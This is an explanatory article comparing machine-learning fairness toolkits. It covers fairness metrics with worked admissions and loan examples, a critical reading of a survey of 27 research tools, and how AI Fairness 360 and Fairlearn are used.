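# How fairness assessment toolkits for machine learning compare in automation and in expressing domain-specific fairness

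## What a fairness assessment involves

A fairness toolkit is software that measures unfairness in a dataset or machine-learning model, and some toolkits also reduce it. Banks, employers and universities use machine learning to help decide who gets credit, an interview or a place, and a model that learns from past decisions can repeat the unfairness in them. *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) cites Amazon, whose recruitment software penalised women who applied for IT jobs.

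Fairness assessment toolkits differ in how much of the work they automate and in whether users can specify what unfairness means in a particular field, since fairness may mean something different in university admissions than in credit decisions. Knowing what an assessment involves helps in comparing toolkits on either point, and much of the work isn't computation.

### The four steps and who takes them

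d'Aloisio and colleagues looked at how three widely adopted toolkits behave (Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn), read the foundational papers on bias, and drew from both a workflow of four steps: define the bias, specify the analysis, implement it, judge the result. Three kinds of expert share the work. The domain expert knows the field, and at a university might be the person in charge of admissions. The legal expert knows which regulations apply. The data scientist knows the metrics and can program them.

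The domain expert and the legal expert define the bias. They choose the sensitive attribute, the variable by which the assessment will compare groups, such as gender or age. They also choose the favourable outcome, the prediction that counts as a benefit, and name a privileged group, which the system may favour, and an unprivileged group, which it may disadvantage. If they worry that a university's model discriminates against women, the attribute is gender, the favourable outcome is admission, the privileged group is men and the unprivileged group is women. This description is a bias model. It states who may suffer a disadvantage in a domain, by which attribute and in which outcome. It does not depend on a particular dataset or machine learning model, so the university can use it again for next year's applications.

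These choices can be harder than they look. A prediction that a customer will sign up for a term deposit is good for the bank but may not benefit the customer financially, so the favourable outcome depends on whose interest the experts have in mind. The groups also don't have to consist of people. Programs that recommend code libraries to software developers tend to recommend the popular ones. In this case, the sensitive attribute is popularity, the favourable outcome is a recommendation, and the unprivileged group consists of libraries that few projects use.

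All three experts help specify the analysis. They agree on a definition of fairness in words, for instance that men and women should have the same probability of admission. The data scientist proposes a metric that fits the definition and works with the domain expert to collect a dataset of the model's predictions and each applicant's gender. Somebody also has to record which column holds gender, which code in it stands for women and which value means admission. If the column holds a quantity, such as the number of projects that use a library, somebody has to choose the threshold above which a library counts as popular; d'Aloisio and colleagues count the top fifth as popular.

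Analyses based on the same bias model can disagree. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, describes graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Across the whole university, men were more likely to be admitted. When the data were split by department, they showed a bias against women in only four of 85 departments and a bias against men in six. The results differed because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Splitting the data also makes the groups smaller, which can make the results less reliable. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text that uses Fairlearn on synthetic hiring data, splits applicants by gender and test score. One of the resulting groups has 22 people, too few for a reliable rate.

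The data scientist writes a program that reads the dataset and computes each metric. Everyone then reviews the results. The data scientist can explain that a value of zero means equal admission rates, but the domain and legal experts judge whether a departure from zero is serious enough to call the system unfair.

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* divides the work differently, into four steps: identifying the types of harm, identifying the groups that might suffer them, quantifying the harms, and comparing them across groups. The first two steps cover roughly the same ground as a bias definition, but they start from harm to people and leave out causes. Fairlearn leaves them out because, according to its *Fairness in Machine Learning*, causes such as prejudice in the data and a shortage of data about a group are hard to tell apart and often make each other worse. The list has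 no separate step for the verdict.

### Group fairness and individual fairness

Group fairness means treating groups equally on some statistic, such as the admission rate. Individual fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, whatever group they belong to. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, illustrate individual fairness with two applicants who have identical grades and test scores, whom the university should consider equally. Admitting an applicant only because the rector is a relative is also individual bias, and comparing men with women would not reveal it.

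Measuring individual fairness requires defining what "similar" means. The consistency metric in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) finds each person's nearest neighbours in the data, five by default, and checks how far their labels agree. Who counts as a neighbour depends on which columns are included and how the program measures distance. Choosing these is again a judgement about the domain, even if it looks like a technical setting.

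Withholding a sensitive attribute such as gender from the model is usually not enough to make it fair, because many ordinary columns correlate slightly with gender and together can reveal it. The assessor still needs the attribute to define the groups being compared.

### The standard metrics and their three families

Write Ŷ for the model's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for the favourable outcome. Write Y for the actual outcome or true label, so that Y = 1 means that the applicant really was qualified, and A for the sensitive attribute. A vertical bar reads "given". The most common metric compares how often each group receives the favourable outcome:

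Statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = unprivileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = privileged)

IBM's documentation defines the difference as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so zero means equal rates and a negative value means that the unprivileged group fares worse. Fairlearn calls the same idea demographic parity and subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. Its figure therefore works for more than two groups, but it is never negative and doesn't show on its own which group fared worse.

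Equal opportunity looks only at people who deserved the favourable outcome, and compares the share of them who got it, the true positive rate:

Equal opportunity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = unprivileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = privileged)

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, meaning that unqualified applicants from both groups have the same chance of slipping through:

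P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = unprivileged) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = privileged), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds involves two gaps, so a toolkit that reports it as a single number has to combine them. Fairlearn reports the larger gap. *Group Fairness Metrics* mentions averaging them as an alternative, so two toolkits may report different equalized odds values for the same model.

Predictive parity turns the question round. Among the people who received the favourable outcome, it compares the share who deserved it:

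P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = unprivileged) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = privileged)

Researchers sort these metrics into three families by the kind of statistical independence each one tests. Independence requires that the prediction be unrelated to the sensitive attribute (Ŷ ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "statistically independent of"), which is what statistical parity tests. Separation requires the same among people with the same actual outcome (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y). Equalized odds tests this fully, and equal opportunity tests it in part. Sufficiency requires that, once the prediction is known, group membership add no information about the actual outcome (Y ⊥ A | Ŷ). Predictive parity tests this for favourable predictions. Das and colleagues use this standard assignment, but *How Fair Are We?* swaps the first two labels, placing statistical parity under separation and equal opportunity under independence.

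The families also need different data. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that statistical parity requires no record of the actual outcome, and they give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Equalized odds and predictive parity do require that record, which is often unavailable. A university, for example, doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

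### One university, several verdicts

In an invented example, a university's model admits 300 of 1,000 men and 75 of 500 women. The admission rates are 0.30 and 0.15, so the statistical parity difference is 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. If the experts have agreed to tolerate a gap of up to 0.2 in either direction, the model passes. d'Aloisio and colleagues report the same value and tolerance, and the verdict "Fair", for the university case in their evaluation.

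Dividing the rates instead of subtracting them gives 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, so a woman who applies has half a man's chance of admission. AIF360 computes this ratio as "disparate impact". A common cutoff is 0.8, a figure from US federal employment law, and the model fails it by a wide margin.

Both calculations use the same data and model, but their results diverge because the difference does not reflect how scarce the places are. Had the university admitted 90 per cent of the men and 75 per cent of the women, the difference would again be −0.15, but the ratio would be 0.83 and the model would pass both tests. A university that admitted 19 per cent of the men and no women would also stay within a tolerance of 0.2 for the difference. That result is hard to defend, which suggests that a tolerance makes little sense until someone has looked at the rates themselves.

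The two measures also disagree in the synthetic hiring data of *Group Fairness Metrics*, where a simple trained model selects 23 per cent of men, 15 per cent of women and 11 per cent of non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 0.12 and the smallest ratio is 0.48, so the model again passes the difference test at 0.2 and fails the ratio test at 0.8. Some toolkits supply a default range. Holistic AI, another library, lists −0.1 to 0.1 for several of its difference measures, and with that range the invented university would fail the difference test as well. With a default, users don't have to choose a limit themselves, but the default isn't evidence that 0.1 is the right limit for admissions.

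We have not yet considered which applicants were qualified. Suppose a panel reads all 1,500 applications and judges 400 men and 50 women to be qualified. Of these, the model had admitted 240 men and 30 women.

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 50 | |
| Admissions | 300 | 75 | |
| Qualified applicants with a place | 240 | 30 | |
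| Admission rate (independence) | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| True positive rate (separation) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| False positive rate (separation) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Qualified share of those with a place (sufficiency) | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, so a data scientist who had proposed that metric would report that the model is fair, without needing any tolerance. Predictive parity fails by 0.40. A rejected male applicant could cite that figure as a sign of leniency towards women, the opposite of the complaint that started the assessment.

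When groups have different base rates, or actual shares of qualified people (here 0.4 and 0.1), the common criteria cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. For instance, Bargh and colleagues show that only a random classifier, whose predictions are unrelated to who is qualified, can then satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Its designers had made it fair in the sense of predictive parity. A later investigation applied equalized odds and found that the software wrongly flagged African American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Both findings could be correct. Fairlearn's maintainers point out that such conflicts come from different understandings of fairness and have no mathematical solution.

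They do suggest that demographic parity may suit a case where the data are known to contain bias. Equalized odds may suit one where the historical record is sound and both kinds of error matter about equally. Equal opportunity may suit one where wrongly rejecting someone does far more harm than wrongly accepting someone. For the invented university, the choice depends on whether the panel judged applicants fairly. If its members undervalued women's applications, the zeros in the table are very weak evidence of fairness, since they show only that the model is as fair as the panel was. If the panel judged well, the low admission rate for women reflects a difference that arose before anyone applied, and the university has to decide whether it is responsible for addressing that difference.

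The verdict therefore depends on which metric is chosen, whether it is calculated as a difference or a ratio, what tolerance is allowed, and whose judgement of merit goes into the column for Y. A toolkit can compute every row of the table, but the university has to make these choices itself.

### Measuring a gap and enforcing a limit

Reporting that the gap is −0.15 is a separate task from producing a model whose gap stays below, say, 0.05. The second task belongs to mitigation, which means reducing measured unfairness. Das and colleagues divide mitigation methods into those that alter the data before training, those that constrain the training itself, and those that adjust the predictions afterwards. Fairlearn uses separate terms for the two tasks. A parity constraint is a condition on the model's behaviour, and a disparity metric measures how far a model departs from it.

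A useful fairness metric can be a poor target. The university could bring its statistical parity difference to zero by admitting another 75 women chosen at random from those it had rejected. Fairlearn's guide raises this concern about using demographic parity as a training constraint, because the constraint fixes how many people the model selects from each group but not which ones. One method in EthicML, another fairness library, does flip predictions at random until the rates match.

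A toolkit can measure a gap with any function that returns a number, but to enforce a limit it needs an algorithm that can search for a better model under that limit. Such algorithms don't accept every function, so a user who adds a measure to a toolkit may be unable to train a model under a limit on that measure.

### Automation and expressiveness

Automation is how much of the assessment workflow a toolkit carries out or guides without hand-written code. Implementation is the easiest step to automate, because writing the program is mostly routine once the analysis is fixed. A toolkit can also guide the specification with a menu of metrics or a form for the column names, and it can compare the result with a tolerance and print "fair" or "biased". For the first step, it can at most offer blanks to fill in, because the contents have to come from people who know the domain. D'Aloisio and colleagues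 apply a narrower test of whether the tool assesses fairness by generating the source code itself.

Expressiveness is how far a toolkit lets users state their own bias models, custom metrics and metric compositions. A custom metric is a fairness measure that the user defines because the toolkit doesn't include it. For the library recommender, d'Aloisio and colleagues use the proportion of recommendations that are unpopular libraries, a metric from research on recommender systems. Metric composition means building a new measure from existing ones or parts of them. Das and colleagues give the example of equal accuracy, which compares ordinary accuracy across groups.

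A toolkit can support custom metrics in two ways, which serve different people. In the first, a programmer writes a function or a class and passes it to the toolkit. *Group Fairness Metrics* does this for the negative predictive value, the share of rejected applicants who really were unqualified, because the underlying machine-learning library has no function for it. A few lines of Python define the metric by swapping the roles of 0 and 1 in an existing measure, and Fairlearn then computes it for every group. This is easy for a data scientist, but the person in charge of admissions, who knows what ought to count as unfair, probably can't do it.

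The second way is a domain-specific language, a small formal language for one kind of task. Here the task is stating bias models and metrics, and the language is meant for people who don't program. The user writes the sensitive attribute, the favourable outcome and the two groups under fixed headings, and software translates the text into a program. d'Aloisio and colleagues say that domain and legal experts can use MODNESS, their own tool of this type, to write the bias definition without a data scientist. In their examples, though, the data scientist still proposes the metrics.

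In a comparison of toolkits, an empty cell under "custom metrics" may mean that no one can add a metric, or only that the toolkit has no notation for one, even though a programmer could add it in a few hours.

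## How many toolkits exist, and a comparison of 27 of them

Nobody has a complete list of fairness toolkits, and the number depends on what counts as one. The two inventories that come closest are a search of the code-hosting site GitHub, which found about sixty open-source projects, and a survey by d'Aloisio and colleagues, which covers 27 tools from software-engineering research. The survey is directly relevant to expressiveness because it scores each tool on what it lets users define, as well as on what it automates. However, it has enough gaps and contradictions that its counts need checking.

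### About sixty open-source projects

Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) ran the GitHub search for *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* They started with a set of toolkits from an earlier catalogue. They searched GitHub for phrases from the projects' descriptions, such as "AI fairness" and "bias mitigation", and for the lines of code given in the documentation for loading each toolkit into a program. A keyword could return from 300 to 13,200 results, so they kept only the top ten for each keyword, having noticed that only the first seven or eight tended to be genuine fairness tools.

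The count of sixty toolkits is a minimum. A search like this favours tools that resemble the ones already in the catalogue, and its technical keywords came only from Python tools. It also can't find software that companies keep private.

Two related papers support only a rough estimate of about sixty toolkits. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) gives three totals: 50 projects in the abstract, 61 in the introduction and 62 in the findings. The 62 consists of 14 toolkits from the earlier catalogue and 48 new ones. A companion study, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025), also counts 62 but starts from ten earlier toolkits.

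Some of the sixty toolkits don't measure anything. Deon, for example, is a checklist of ethical questions for data scientists to discuss. In the companion study, a quarter of the active projects and 11 per cent of the inactive ones offer only guidance of this kind. If we count only toolkits that measure unfairness, the total is probably nearer 50.

Companies built 43 per cent of the projects, universities 40 per cent and individuals 17 per cent. The company projects attract the most outside interest. Programmers had copied ("forked") AIF360 838 times and Fairlearn 418 times to modify the code or contribute to it, while most projects by universities and individuals had far fewer forks.

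Few of the projects serve a single domain. Mim and colleagues name five:

- fairMLHealth, for health care
- Siren, for online news recommendations
- fair-energy-ai, for energy management
- LangTest, for language models
- Embetter, for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers

The last two are specific to a technology, so only three of the five are specific to an application domain, such as university admissions. The companion study uses a looser test and calls a project generic if its documentation names no application area or technology. By that test, 82 per cent of the projects that analyse data or models are generic.

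Mim and colleagues see a gap that researchers could fill with more domain-specific tools. But a generic tool may suit a particular domain if its users can specify the groups, the outcome and the metric. Few specialised tools exist, so most users depend on how well a generic one lets them do this.

### How long the projects last

To judge which projects still had active maintainers, Mim and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,003 GitHub projects labelled by earlier researchers, using features such as the number of contributors, the issues users had reported and the longest gap between code changes. It classified 32.2 per cent of the fairness projects as active and 62.7 per cent as inactive. The owners had archived the other 5.1 per cent, making them read-only. These percentages match 19, 37 and 3 projects out of 59, but don't fit any of the three totals given in the paper. The companion study,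 which simply counted a project as active if anyone had changed its code in the past year, also found that about a third were active.

The abstract adds that 53 per cent of the projects became inactive within their first three years. The paper doesn't show the calculation, and its section on lifespans has a chart but doesn't give this count. The figure is plausible, given that nearly two thirds of the projects were inactive by the time of the study, but it is less well supported than the classifier's results.

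Inactive software may still run, but it may stop working if the libraries it depends on change and nobody updates it. That could be a problem for a university that wants to repeat an assessment every year. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. The owners of inactive projects had made more of the changes themselves, which would be consistent with relying on one person, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

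Specialised projects didn't necessarily fade faster. Siren, one person's project, had low but steady activity between 2019 and 2024. LangTest grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, when large language models became popular.

### An earlier comparison of six

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared the features of six prominent toolkits, including AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. Lee explains in the abstract for a 2021 talk on the paper that few people had studied whether such toolkits were fit for commercial use. The researchers therefore also held a focus group and an interview, and surveyed practitioners.

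Thirunahari's class slides, also titled *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list the gaps Lee and Singh found. Toolkits gave little guidance on choosing a metric, their results needed translating for people without technical training, and they were hard to adapt to specific use cases. d'Aloisio and colleagues cite Lee and Singh to support their claim that users need a dedicated language for stating fairness criteria. The difficulty of adapting toolkits is limited evidence for this claim, since a well-documented way to add a Python function might also solve the problem.

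### How the survey chose its 27 tools

d'Aloisio and colleagues searched 16 software-engineering venues, eleven conferences and five journals, for papers published from 2017 to 2023. They looked in titles and abstracts for three sets of keywords. The first set covered fairness and bias, the second machine learning, and the third tools, definitions, audits and tests. Only 15 papers matched all three sets, so they also accepted papers that matched the fairness set and one of the others.

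The two searches found 51 and 56 papers, or 107 in total, and removing duplicates left 61. A paper could appear in both searches only if it matched all three sets, which accounts for only 15 of the 46 duplicates removed.

Two authors then screened the titles and abstracts independently, and the two senior authors reviewed the selection. They kept papers that offered an automatic or semi-automatic way to assess fairness, and left out surveys, position papers and papers about making models fairer. They report that 26 papers remained, but their table has 27 rows.

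The extra row may come from ADF and EIDIG, two related tools that search for individuals whom a neural network treats unfairly. Both belong in the table, because the reference list shows that they come from different teams, each led by someone called Zhang. But d'Aloisio and colleagues wrongly describe EIDIG as an extension of ADF by the same authors, and their rule of keeping only the latest version of a tool would then have excluded one of the two.

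About half of the 27 generate test cases, which are inputs designed to expose unfair behaviour in a model. Several others mainly reduce bias, despite the rule against papers on making models fairer. MAAT, for instance, combines a model trained for fairness with one trained for performance, and LTDD removes the biased part of the training data. One entry, iRec2.0, recommends workers for crowdsourced jobs. Few of the 27 are toolkits that a person in charge of admissions could readily use.

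The toolkits' developers also tended to evaluate them on the same few datasets. According to the survey's list of use cases, 15 of the 27 used the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Fourteen used a German credit dataset, ten the COMPAS data on reoffending, and eight data from a bank's telephone marketing. Each dataset comes with familiar sensitive attributes and an obvious outcome to predict, so a developer who works only with these has little reason to let users define new attributes or outcomes.

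### Six features and their counts

d'Aloisio and colleagues scored each tool on six features, which they drew from the four steps of the assessment workflow. The table gives the number of ticks for each.

| Feature | What earns a tick | Tools with a tick, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias definition | Assessing group bias, individual bias or both | 27 (11 group only, 11 individual only, 5 both) |
| Abstract bias definition | Letting users state their own bias model | 2 (Astraea, FairML) |
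| Custom metric | Letting users define additional metrics | 2 (Themis, Fairway) |
| Metric composition | Combining metrics into new ones | 1 (MANILA) |
| Automated assessment | Assessing fairness by generating the source code | 22 |
| Availability | Being publicly available | 24 |

The second, third and fourth features concern expressiveness. Only five tools have a tick for any of them, and none has more than one. Astraea uses a grammar to generate test sentences for language software, and users can write their own for a new kind of bias. FairML and MANILA generate programs from a description of the analysis. Themis generates test cases, and Fairway looks for bias in training data and removes it.

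d'Aloisio and colleagues conclude that existing tools offer a good degree of automation but little customisation, and that their own tool, MODNESS, fills the gap by supporting all six features. They chose the features themselves, however, and the three that concern expressiveness describe what they built MODNESS to do. MODNESS was bound to do well on such a list. Guidance for the user, which MODNESS lacks, is not among the six, although they do include it in a later comparison with FairML and MANILA.

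### Where the scores conflict

The scores for automation are the least reliable. A tick is supposed to mean that a toolkit generates source code, but d'Aloisio and colleagues mention only FairML and MANILA as doing so, and say that these two "go a step further" than the rest. If the definition were applied strictly, only two toolkits would get a tick, instead of 22.

They may have meant something looser, such as running without much manual work, but then the five blanks are puzzling. ExpGA and SBFT both use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, to find individuals whom a model treats unfairly, yet only ExpGA has a tick for automation. Elsewhere the authors write that all the tools they investigated offer automatic assessment, which would make the count 27.

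These figures reveal little about how much of the workflow the tools automate. A program that finds a thousand unfair predictions does a different job from one that computes the gap in admission rates and compares it with a tolerance, but each gets a single tick.

FairML's score for abstract bias definitions is also in doubt. It has a tick in the main table but a cross for the same feature in a later table, which compares FairML and MANILA with MODNESS. In the discussion of the main table, Astraea is the only toolkit said to let users define new kinds of bias. Without FairML's tick, the total for this feature falls to one.

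The two custom-metric ticks have little support. d'Aloisio and colleagues state that Themis and Fairway allow custom metrics but don't explain how. They describe Themis as having a graphical interface where the user specifies a dataset's columns, and Fairway as working with two established metrics, equal opportunity and average odds. Neither description mentions a way to add another metric.

In their conclusion, they write that none of the existing tools supported "custom fairness and metric definitions". Taken literally, this contradicts the ticks for Themis and Fairway. It would fit the table if they meant that no tool supports both custom bias definitions and custom metrics, because no tool has a tick for both. In the abstract, they make the safer claim that most current approaches don't support user-defined fairness concepts.

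These problems are in the 2024 preprint. A journal version appeared in *Software and Systems Modeling* in 2025, according to the citation on Ecosyste.ms, a website that indexes open-source software.

### The most widely used toolkits are missing

AIF360 and Fairlearn are not in the table, although d'Aloisio and colleagues based their workflow partly on them. The search could not have found them because its 16 venues included neither IBM's research journal, where the company's researchers described AIF360, nor Microsoft's technical reports, where Microsoft published Fairlearn.

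d'Aloisio and colleagues acknowledge that searching only software-engineering venues might exclude relevant work from machine-learning venues. Their remedy was to apply the inclusion and exclusion criteria carefully. That can improve the choice among the papers a search has found, but it can't recover the ones it missed.

Leaving out Fairlearn may have lowered the count of toolkits that support custom metrics. Fairlearn accepts metrics written in Python, but the survey does not specify whether adding a metric in code counts as support.

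The survey left out AIF360, but three of the 27 toolkits it compares use AIF360, a connection the table's ticks do not show. Fairkit-learn builds on it, and FairML and MANILA take their fairness metrics from it.

### Two tools called Aequitas and two called FairML

Two programs are called Aequitas. The one in the table, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay presented at a software-engineering conference in 2018, searches for inputs that a model treats unfairly. Saleiro and colleagues released the well-known toolkit of that name in the same year, and it audits a model's predictions for differences between groups. *Aequitas Flow* (2024), a paper about a later extension of that toolkit, calls it "our original bias audit toolkit".

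d'Aloisio and colleagues mix up the two. When they list Aequitas among the most adopted toolkits, alongside AIF360 and Fairlearn, they cite the test generator, though they almost certainly mean the audit toolkit. Later they cite the audit toolkit as an example of software that assesses a model's predictions. All three of the toolkits they single out as widely adopted are therefore missing from their table.

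Confusing the two tools named Aequitas can also mislead readers of test results. The survey reports that AITEST outperformed Themis and Aequitas, and that SBFT found more individual unfairness than either. Both comparisons are with the Aequitas test generator, so they don't show any weakness in the audit toolkit, which does a different job.

The name FairML also refers to two different tools. Yohannis and Kolovos presented the one in the table in 2022 at a conference on modelling software. It lets users describe an assessment in a small formal language. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Algorithmic Fairness Testing Tools* describes an older FairML, a Python toolbox for auditing models whose inner workings are hidden. The toolbox estimates how much each input matters to a model's predictions. An audit might show that an admissions model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, but it does not involve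 stating a bias model.

The two inventories use the names Aequitas and FairML for different programs. In the GitHub list from Mim and colleagues, Aequitas audits predictions and FairML estimates the importance of inputs, while in the survey Aequitas generates tests and FairML uses a modelling language. Merging the lists by name would give two programs the scores of two others. Themis could also be confused with themis-ml, a separate Python library that is among the toolkits that supplied keywords for the GitHub search.

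### What the survey can support

The survey supports the fairly narrow claim that, among tools described in software-engineering papers up to 2023, very few let users state their own bias models, define metrics or combine them. Even counting every doubtful tick, only five of the 27 have one for any of the three. Adding the three missing toolkits would not change this. If AIF360, Fairlearn and the Aequitas audit toolkit all earned a tick for custom metrics, the count for that feature would rise from two of 27 to five of 30.

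But counting tools gives a research prototype the same weight as a library with hundreds of forks. Someone assessing a model is much more likely to come across AIF360 or Fairlearn than Fairway, so the share of tools that accept custom metrics could be small even if most users have access to one that does. The survey can't show how many users lack custom metrics, because it leaves out the toolkits they are most likely to use.

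The blanks also don't rule out additions by a programmer, since 24 of the 27 tools are publicly available. The finding is stronger for people who don't program. Only Astraea and FairML have a tick for letting users state a bias model, one of those ticks is disputed, and Astraea's grammar is for language software. The person in charge of admissions therefore has almost no options among these tools.

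## AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn: the two most used libraries

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn are free Python libraries that measure and reduce unfairness, and both let programmers add their own metrics. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) call them the two most popular fairness toolkits, citing about 2,400 GitHub stars for AIF360 and 1,900 for Fairlearn. Stars are bookmarks, so they are better evidence of interest than of use.

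IBM released AIF360 in September 2018. Its team built the library as a summer project to bring methods from many research groups to data scientists in industry (IBM Research, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*). In July 2020 IBM moved the project to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's branch for open-source AI. Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research, and an open-source community now maintains it (Deng, Nagireddy et al., 2022, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*).

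### Versions and upkeep

AIF360 is at version 0.6.1, dated 8 April 2024 on the *aif360* page of piwheels, a site that packages Python libraries for Raspberry Pi computers. Fairlearn is at 0.14.0, dated 7 June 2026 on piwheels' *fairlearn* page. Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* also has an entry for 0.15.0, but piwheels doesn't list that release.

Fairlearn is better maintained than AIF360. Its maintainers have published a release every year since 2021, and the *v0.12.0* notes describe work to keep it compatible with scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. By mid-2026 nobody had changed AIF360's code for more than a year, and the project had 210 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*. Mim, Zohra and colleagues counted a toolkit as active if its code had changed in the past year, so AIF360 would now count as inactive. AIF360 has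 already needed at least one fix because of changes in other software. Its 0.6.1 release notes mention replacing a feature that had been removed from NumPy, the numerical library it depends on.

### A loan model to assess

A hypothetical bank wants to know whether its new loan-approval model treats women unfairly. It tests the model on 300 past loans because it knows which of those borrowers repaid. The test therefore leaves out applicants the bank had rejected. The sensitive attribute is gender, the favourable outcome is receiving a loan, and men are the privileged group.

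| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 200 | 100 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 150 | 50 |
| Borrowers the model would accept | 130 | 50 |
| Borrowers who repaid but whom the model would refuse | 30 | 10 |
| Average cost to a borrower of such a refusal | $400 | $500 |

The model would accept 65 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. In each group, it would wrongly refuse 20 per cent of the people who repaid and wrongly accept 20 per cent of those who didn't. Statistical parity therefore fails by 0.15 and equalized odds holds exactly.

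### AIF360: a dataset object and two groups

AIF360 has an older and a newer interface. In the older one, the user first builds a dataset object, which stores the table and the facts that a fairness metric depends on. The StandardDataset class takes the name of the label column, the values that count as favourable, the names of the sensitive attributes and the privileged values of each. For the bank, these are the repayment column, the value 1, the gender column and "men".

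The programmer then copies the dataset and replaces the true labels in the copy with the model's predictions. The class ClassificationMetric compares the two versions. It also takes the two groups, which the programmer has to write out again as pairs of attributes and values. Each metric is then a single call. The statistical parity difference is −0.15 and the equal opportunity difference is 0.

Another class, BinaryLabelDatasetMetric, takes a single dataset, so the bank could use it to look for a gap in the historical data before training a model. SampleDistortionMetric compares two versions of a dataset person by person, which is useful after an algorithm has altered people's records.

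The newer interface drops these objects and follows the conventions of scikit-learn. The maintainers prefer it and plan to do all future development there, according to AIF360's *Getting Started*. They also warn that the two interfaces can give slightly different results, so a bank that repeats its assessment every year should stay with one of them. The whole calculation fits in one call:

```python
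statistical_parity_difference(repaid, accepted,
                              prot_attr=gender, priv_group="men")
```

This returns −0.15. If the programmer leaves out `accepted`, the function still runs, but AIF360 computes the gap in the true labels instead. For the bank, this is the difference between women's and men's repayment rates, 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. That result describes the borrowers, not the model, and the programmer could not spot the mistake from the number alone.

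### The catalogue of about 70 metrics

Counts of AIF360's metrics vary a little. *AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), an introduction to the library by three IBM employees, gives 77, Deng and colleagues give 71, and the Linux Foundation gives 70. In AIF360's current documentation, the class ClassificationMetric alone has 72 methods, but fewer than thirty of them compare groups, and many of those are the same comparison expressed as a difference and as a ratio. Seven of the 72 are second names for other methods, such as "recall" and "sensitivity" for the true positive rate, and thirteen are plain counts, such as the number of false positives.

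Some of the methods need care. The average odds difference adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in true positive rates and halves the sum:

Average odds difference = ½ [(FPR_unprivileged − FPR_privileged) + (TPR_unprivileged − TPR_privileged)]

AIF360's average odds difference can be zero even when the model does not satisfy equality of odds, although the documentation says that zero means it does. The metric averages the gaps between groups in false positive rate and true positive rate, and these gaps can cancel. If the false positive rate were 0.1 higher for women than for men and the true positive rate were 0.1 lower, the average would be zero. AIF360 also has a version that averages the absolute gaps and another that reports the larger gap. Both are safer choices because the gaps cannot cancel.

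Another family treats fairness as the equal distribution of a benefit among individuals. AIF360 gives each person the benefit b = Ŷ − Y + 1. A borrower who repaid but whom the model refuses gets 0, anyone whom the model classifies correctly gets 1, and a defaulter who gets a loan receives 2. The Theil index then measures how unequal these benefits are, where n is the number of people and μ the average benefit:

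Theil index = (1/n) Σ (b/μ) ln(b/μ)

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. Of the bank's 300 borrowers, 40 have a benefit of 0, 240 have 1 and 20 have 2, so the mean benefit μ is 0.93 and the index is about 0.17. The scale for b is an assumption about the domain, and it suits credit only roughly, because a refusal that costs someone $50 counts the same as one that costs $5,000.

Mahoney and colleagues' advice on choosing a metric resembles Fairlearn's. They recommend statistical parity to people who hold that "we're all equal" and blame differences in the data on structural bias, and equalized odds to people who trust the data. For the bank, statistical parity gives a gap of −0.15 and equalized odds a gap of 0. IBM Research admitted at the launch that choosing among the metrics and algorithms "may be confusing" and added guidance to the website.

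AIF360's detectors can also search the data for a subgroup that the user hasn't named and that a model treats especially badly, such as women under 30 who rent their homes. This automates a small part of defining the bias, but the domain expert still has to decide whether the subgroup matters or is a chance pattern in the data.

### Mitigation, and IBM's limits on AIF360's use

AIF360 had nine mitigation algorithms at its launch and ten by early 2020. Version 0.4.0 of AIF360 (2021) added two more, which its developers took from Fairlearn. Reweighing is one of the simplest. It leaves people's records alone and gives each combination of group and label a weight before training:

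Weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

Of the bank's 300 borrowers, a third are women, two thirds repaid, and a sixth are women who repaid. Women who repaid therefore get a weight of (1/3 × 2/3) / (1/6) = 1.33, and men who repaid get 0.89. With these weights, two thirds of each group count as having repaid, and a model trained on the data is less likely to favor men. The bank then has to measure the model's predictions again to see whether they are acceptable.

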